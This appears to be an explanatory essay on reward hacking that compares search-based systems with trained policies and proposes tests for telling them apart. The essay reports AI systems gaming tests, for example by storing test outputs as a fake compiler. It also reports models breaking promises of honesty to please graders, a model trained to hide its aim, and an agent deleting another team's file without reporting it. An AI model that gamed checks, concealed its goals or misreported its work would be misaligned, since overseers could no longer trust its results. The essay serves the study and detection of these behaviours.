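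The reasoning that the model wrote before each program probably explains this result. In half of these texts the model mentioned the tests, in 32 percent it said it intended to pass them, and in 20 percent it noticed that one was wrong. In one text, it considered adding a condition to get around the faulty test, then wrote the correct function. Training with the instruction deleted taught the model to raise such ideas unprompted.

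The effect depended on how often the model already exploited tests. The same 146 answers increased exploitation in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more exploitation than leaving it in.

Turner, who supervised the project, saw the result as support for the view that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. A reader of the post replied that the result supports a weaker claim, that training on written reasoning makes a model write such reasoning more often. That doesn't show that training strengthens the hidden computation behind an answer, because gradient descent makes whatever change most easily raises the probability of the same text. Training on the programs without the reasoning would help settle this, and the researchers agreed it would be worth doing.

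They also say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models exploit tests today. The experiment is small and covers one kind of task, but a company that checked only the final programs would have approved all 146 answers.

Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to exploit rewards but contain no demonstrations of it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they report that this training could increase or decrease exploitation, though they present the work as preliminary.

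Search does not avoid this problem, because best-of-n sampling draws its candidates from a trained chatbot. If the training data gave the chatbot a tendency to cheat, many of the candidates will cheat, and even an accurate scorer can only choose among the rest.

### What the Gray Swan figures can show

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the results of running 20 models through the same 25 scenarios. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

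| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Small differences in the table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The averages also don't show which scenarios the cheating happened in. With 25 scenarios run five times each, a model that cheated in a single run would score 0.8 percent, and one that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the rest would score 8 percent.

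The gap may reflect how much cheating each model learned in training. Differences in the tasks can't explain it, because every model faced the same ones. Differences in reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it acts, could explain part of it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at low and high effort, which for some of them meant 2,480 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning. All six exploited the settings more often at high effort, though the error bars overlapped for three. Two Claude models exploited them at least as often with no reasoning at all. An effect this weak and irregular is unlikely to produce an 80-fold gap.

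The set-up can have a much larger effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Among agents given a new problem and an empty record, 70 percent cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had not.

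Nobody retrained these agents between conditions, so the differences came entirely from what they had read. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* also found that small changes to a prompt could greatly alter the results. Gray Swan used the same scenarios for every model, so differences in prompts can't directly explain the gap between models. But a sentence that reduces exploitation in one model may have no effect on another, so different wording could still change the size of the gap and perhaps the ranking.

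The gap is therefore good evidence that the models differ in their tendency to cheat. Training, broadly defined, probably accounts for much of that difference, since it determines a model's weights. The figures are weak evidence about which part of training is responsible, because the models also differ in size, pretraining text and safety training. Gemini 3.8 Flash might have learned more exploits from faulty rewards than GPT-6.2 Astra did, or OpenAI might have been better at training them away. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' pairs are better evidence that reinforcement learning raises the rate, because each pair shares a starting model.

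Training also produced the low scores. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in fewer than one run in a hundred, training can produce a policy without a strong tendency to exploit tests, at least of the kinds that Gray Swan uses. The tracker did not compare any of these models with a search that optimizes a proxy, so it can't show which method exploits proxies more.

### Where search is harder to check

The advantage of search in the medical example depended on the company keeping all 100 answers. A service that handles millions of questions may keep only the winners, and its records then contain no more information than a trained policy's would. The winner is also the answer that the reward model scored highest, so a reviewer with similar weaknesses will tend to approve it, as an automatic judge did in Bhatnagar's experiment with image models.

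Testing a fixed policy before release also takes fewer answers. Suppose the company asks its trained chatbot 3,000 questions of the kind customers ask and finds no exploits. It can then be 95 percent confident that the exploit rate on such questions is below 0.1 percent, since a higher rate would have produced at least one exploit 95 percent of the time. Testing best-of-100 sampling to the same standard requires 300,000 answers, 100 for each question. Testing the chatbot without selection would not be enough, because selection can make a rare exploit common. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed n or the reward model.

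Such tests depend on recognizing an exploit when it occurs. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in realistic computer tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The method can compare models, or different instructions to the same model, without relying on a judge's opinion. However, it detects only the planted exploits, and a policy may have learned others.

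Passing a test is also weaker evidence about a policy that hides what it does. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models while concealing this aim, then had four teams investigate it. Three teams found the aim, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) has since provided a public version on which others can try their methods. Because the Anthropic researchers deliberately trained the model to conceal its aim, the exercise shows that a policy can hide an exploit, but not how often ordinary training produces such a policy.

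### Tests for each kind

For search, the most direct test is to vary n and have people rate the selected outputs. The company should include large values of n, because Khalaf and colleagues found that a reward model trained on few comparisons could produce a gain at small n that disappeared as n grew.

A second scorer can test both methods if it wasn't used in selection or training and doesn't share the first scorer's errors. For programs, this could be a set of hidden tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the test files, and compared ways of catching them. A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. Hidden tests may be more useful where the judge is less reliable.

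With a trained policy, the company can save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and give each copy the same questions. It can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal numbers whether an answer will contain an exploit. Even if the probe predicts well, the policy may not use this information, so the company should also change those numbers and see whether the behaviour changes.

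In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use synthetic documents to give a model contrasting beliefs and test whether its policy aims at the score. If the beliefs differ in what earns reward, a policy that seeks reward should change its behaviour with them, while one that is trying to do the task should not.

| Test | System | Result | Likely meaning |
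|---|---|---|---|
| Vary n | Search | Rated quality rises, then falls | Strong selection is exploiting the reward model |
| Vary n | Search | Quality falls from the start | The reward model misranks even ordinary answers |
| Vary n | Search | Quality keeps rising | No overoptimization yet at the values tested |
| Remove the scorer | Search | The exploit becomes much rarer | Selection was favouring it |
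| Remove the scorer | Search | The exploit stays as common | The chatbot already had the habit |
| Remove every sign of a score from the prompt | Policy | The exploit remains | It is a general habit |
| Remove every sign of a score from the prompt | Policy | The exploit disappears | It may return wherever the policy can guess at a score |
| Use a held-out scorer | Both | Only the original score improves | The system is probably exploiting the proxy |
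| Use a held-out scorer | Both | Both scores improve | Quality has improved, or the scorers share an error |
| Compare checkpoints | Policy | The exploit grows more common during training | Training taught or strengthened it |
| Compare checkpoints | Policy | The exploit was as common at the start | It came from earlier training |
| Probe the weights | Policy | Changing an internal signal changes the exploit | The policy uses that signal to produce it |
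| Probe the weights | Policy | The probe finds nothing | Weak evidence of safety, since the probe may have missed it |

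## Policies that learn to search and systems that combine both

The tests for search and for trained policies assume that the company knows which it is dealing with, but many systems contain both. Training can produce a network that searches internally, a trained policy can guide a search, and developers can run a search over a trained policy's outputs. When such a system exploits its proxy, the company needs to know which component is responsible, because sampling fewer answers won't remove a behavior the policy learned in training, and retraining the chatbot won't stop a search from using a flawed scorer.

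### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela combines a tree search with a neural network that suggests moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network processes each position in a single pass through 15 layers and cannot try out moves on a board. But it was trained to copy the results of an earlier version's tree search, so it might have learned to look ahead by itself.

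Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that altered the network's choice of move. They then copied the internal numbers for a single square from the changed position into the network's run on the original one. If the network relies on those numbers, it should become less likely to find the right move. When they copied the layer 10 numbers for the square where the player's second move would land, the log-odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. A simple classifier could also identify that square from the network's internal numbers 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for an untrained network.

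Search requires comparing alternatives, not just looking ahead along one line of play, and Jenner and colleagues did not test for such comparison. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) did, using 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disrupting the squares that matter for one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, though the seventh was faint. This is some evidence of learned search, and the short range fits Millidge's view that a fixed number of steps makes powerful search difficult. Neither study identifies the score by which the network prefers one line to another.

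The network can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network would have played the winning move if stopped at an earlier layer but finally chose a different one. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. In 97 percent of them, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose. The winning line usually involved a sacrifice, but the network usually chose a quiet move. When the researchers weakened the later layers' bias toward safe play, the network solved 72 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

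They also ran the training search on the same puzzles to check whether the training target was at fault. The search gave the correct move 93 percent of its visits on average, so the target would have been right if these positions had come up in training. The network failed because it applied a pattern learned from ordinary games to positions where that pattern doesn't hold.

A similar habit could hide an exploit. Suppose the company's chatbot can work out internally which answer the reward model would overrate, but has learned to be too cautious to give it. Tests of its output would show nothing wrong, and later training that weakened the caution could lead the chatbot to start giving that answer.

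### A Sokoban network with its own objective

Researchers know more about learned search in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. One network learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, without a planner or a model of the game. It repeats its calculations three times before each move and carries the results over to the next move.

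Bush, Chung and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from such a network's internal state, where it would push each box (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The predicted pushes formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one level, the network first planned a short route, then switched to a longer one because the short one was blocked. Changing the internal plan changed the network's actions. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that the plan predicts actions about 50 steps ahead (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). The network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to calculate.

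*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the procedure. For each square and direction, the network stores numbers that are high if a box on that square is going to move that way. Its connections extend these paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which travel back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Wiping the 59 groups of stored numbers that hold plans cut the network's solve rate by 57.6 percent, while wiping the other 37 groups cut it by 10.5 percent.

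Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that is itself an optimizer. Its internal score differs from its training reward, which favours short routes by subtracting 0.1 for every step. The stored numbers don't include a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a short path meet sooner. The researchers used this knowledge to get it to take the longer of two paths.

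The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it matters for deciding what to fix. The training reward already penalized long routes, so correcting the reward would not have helped.

### Which score a reasoning model uses

Some language models can repeat their internal calculations before answering, much as the Sokoban network does. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one such model, which first spread probability over several possible answers and then concentrated it on one. In 32 percent of cases the model later moved away from that answer, which raised its accuracy by 34 percent. Making the wrong answers less plausible shortened the exploration by 54 percent.

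Written reasoning gives a model still more room to search, because each word it writes feeds into the next calculation. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out that OpenAI's o1 frequently returned to the same logical points while solving a mathematics problem, and that DeepSeek's R1 often evaluated its own steps. This written reasoning looks like search, but it doesn't show what the model's evaluations measure.

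A reasoning model normally has no access to the reward model that trained it, so it has to use its own estimates. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trained small models to write a special marker when an attempt should return to an earlier step. On an arithmetic puzzle, the training improved accuracy substantially even when the models never went back. The paper suggests that the marker works as a judgement of the attempt's quality, replacing a reward model. If the company trained its chatbot to make such judgements from the reward model's scores, the chatbot could also learn the reward model's shared errors.

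The estimates might concern whether an answer is right, whether the user would want it, or whether a grader would reward it. Højmark and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by applying their test with contrasting documents to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. One copy of each checkpoint learned that graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and a second copy learned the reverse. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

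| Version of o3 | Promises broken if graders reward finishing | Promises broken if graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise about as often without any documents as it did in the 87 percent condition. The two late copies had the same history of real rewards, so the difference between them must come from what they learned from the documents. The late version was therefore following a score it had inferred, and a false document could alter that score without any change to the training proxy. In a separate set of coding tests, the models also became more likely during training to follow graders' supposed preferences on style, such as single or double quotation marks. Their choices between users, developers and the law changed much less.

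These experiments show whose preferences a model follows, but not whether it compares options before it acts. The model could have learned a direct habit of doing what graders like. Its written reasoning gives some evidence of deliberate comparison. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, both versions reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so at least some of those actions came without any written mention of a grader.

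A model's guess about how it is being scored can also lead to good behaviour. In negotiations described in *SCARCE* (2026), the model GLM-5.3 sometimes had zero seconds left before its deadline. It guessed that the exercise was testing whether it would invent a workable bid, and it honestly declared that it had no time left. A company watching only the result would have seen an honest agent, but that honesty depended partly on the model's guess about the test.

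The argument that extra computing power does not push a policy towards exploits doesn't hold for a model that compares options in this way. More reasoning lets the model check more candidates against its picture of the grader, and that picture can contain errors that the real grader doesn't have.

### Search that stays near a trained policy

AlphaZero, Leela and MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, use a trained policy to decide which moves their search examines. Each step of the search follows the move a with the highest value of

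Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + m(a)).

Q(a) is the search's current estimate of the value of move a. P(a), called the prior, is the probability the policy assigns to that move. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, and m(a) is the number of those visits on which it chose move a. In MuZero, the weight c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with N. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried.

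Suppose the policy gives a familiar move a prior of 50 percent, and the search rates that move 0.3 higher than an untried move. If the untried move has a prior of 1 percent, the search will first try it after about 650 visits. If its prior is 0.1 percent, that takes about 23,000 visits. The prior therefore keeps a search with a limited budget away from exploits that the policy would almost never choose. But the bonus for an untried move keeps growing, so a search with enough computing power will reach it.

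This restraint matters especially for MuZero. AlphaZero and Leela have the rules of chess, so their search always gets the correct position after a move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that MuZero learns a model of the game by training it to predict rewards, values and moves. The learned model is a proxy for the real game, and a search can go wrong wherever the model's predictions are wrong.

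In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the video game Breakout. They compared the learned models' predictions with the actual results of the same actions. Predictions a few steps ahead were accurate for the agent's usual behaviour, but errors grew with the number of steps and were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to take. In the pole and landing tasks, models saved early in training gave very inaccurate evaluations of the policies the same agents learned later, so a search using an early model would have had trouble identifying a better policy even if it found one.

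He and colleagues then gave every action the same prior, so the search could go anywhere. To isolate the learned model, they also replaced the network's value estimates with random play inside the model. This search failed completely on the landing task and Breakout. When they restored the trained prior, planning did better than the policy alone on the pole and landing tasks, but not on Breakout. They found that the prior helped in the pole task by steering the search towards actions for which the model's predictions were more accurate.

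The learned model was thus the source of the errors, and the trained policy kept the search away from many of them. The experiment does not establish that the search failed by selecting actions the model overrated, since a planner can also fail because its model underrates good actions. But the policy restrains the search in much the same way as a penalty on KL divergence, and it has the same drawback, which is that it also discourages good actions that are unusual.

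Leela's forgotten puzzles show this drawback. With enough visits, the tree search finds the winning sacrifice even though the network's final output gives it a low probability. It needs fewer visits if it takes its prior from the second-to-last layer, before the bias toward safe play has its full effect. On puzzles that the network already solves, the final layer's prior works better.

In Go, search partly made up for flaws in a trained network. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by leading it into positions its network misjudges. KataGo lost less often when it searched more positions per move, but it still lost some games. Its search uses the same network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, so even extensive search can fail to correct the network's errors.

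### Search wrapped around a coding agent

Coding agents make it easier to change the policy and the search separately. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave several agents 30 programming tasks, from a 1,500-line program that reads data files to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. For each task, the agent receives a written specification and a set of tests, and an outer search decides which of its attempts to develop further.

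Each visible test checks one feature, while hidden tests check the combinations of features that the specification calls for. In a database task, separate visible tests check joining two tables and grouping the results, and a hidden test checks both in one query. The visible pass rate is the proxy, and the amount by which it exceeds the hidden pass rate measures how far it overstates the program's quality.

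Zhao and colleagues compared three search methods. Linear keeps revising one program and returns the last version. Autoresearch also revises one program but returns the version with the highest visible score. AIDE grows a tree of versions and develops the most promising ones. All four researchers work for Weco AI, the company that develops AIDE.

With Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was about 43 to 48 points under all three methods. With Codex, AIDE gave the highest hidden score and Autoresearch the largest gap. With OpenCode, AIDE gave the largest gap. These mixed results give little reason to think the company's interest in AIDE distorted the comparison. Changing the model had a clearer effect. Weaker models passed almost as many visible tests as stronger ones but far fewer hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the search method matters less than the model's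 capability.

That does not rule out search as a cause, because every run searched against the visible tests in some way. More search steps did not remove the gap, and for Codex and Claude Code it grew later in the search. An earlier version of the study gives better evidence of search's effect. Agents spent 100 steps speeding up small pieces of code for graphics processors, and the researchers checked whether training a whole model with that code also became faster. The gap between success on the small pieces and in full training grew from 26.4 points at step 10 to 57.8 points at step 100. The agents' weights stayed the same, so the growth must have come from the search and its accumulated record of attempts.

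In one *SpecBench* run, the trained agent, Codex, and the search system, AIDE, both contributed to an exploit. Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. One version in AIDE's tree was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. For another version, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Codex wrote both versions, and AIDE selected the table over the genuine compiler. AIDE would have kept the genuine compiler if it had selected on hidden tests.

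Such deliberate exploits were rare. Agents more often built features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it is probably lack of skill, which would help explain why weaker models had larger gaps. When they tried to improve the proxy by adding visible tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. These results also suggest that skill matters, since better tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but had no incentive to do it.

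### How a searcher's exploits become a policy's habits

Zhao and colleagues did not train any models, so the lookup table had no effect on Codex's weights. It could have affected them if developers had trained Codex on the search's winning programs. Repeating this training, with each new search starting from the newly trained policy, is called expert iteration. The earlier example, in which three rounds of best-of-16 made a rare exploit nearly universal, was a simple case. Leela's and MuZero's networks also learn this way, by matching the share of visits that the search gave to each move. Sandmann and colleagues see a similar loop in reinforcement learning for reasoning models, which trains a model on its own successful lines of reasoning.

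In chess, the loop mostly passes along good moves, because the rules determine the winner. With a flawed proxy, it can pass along exploits just as efficiently. The training data would keep the fake compiler as an example to copy and lose the genuine one. The stored outputs would be useless for any other task, but an agent could reuse the trick of storing expected outputs wherever it can obtain them.

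The policy probably won't copy every exploit that the search finds. In the forgotten puzzles, the search would have played the sacrifice, but the network had learned a general preference for safe play from other positions. Sandmann and colleagues think that these exact positions most likely never occurred in training, so the network had only that general preference to rely on. If exploits behave like chess moves, expert iteration will mostly pass on those based on shared errors, as other kinds of training do. Confirming this would require tracking particular exploits from a search into the policy trained on it.

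Once the policy has learned an exploit, it no longer steers the search away from that exploit. If a move's prior has risen from 0.1 percent to 50 percent, the search visits it almost from the start, and switching off the search no longer removes the exploit. To trace where the exploit came from, the company can run the checkpoint from each round without search. If the exploit was common in the answers the search selected before it became common in the policy's own answers, the search is the likely source.
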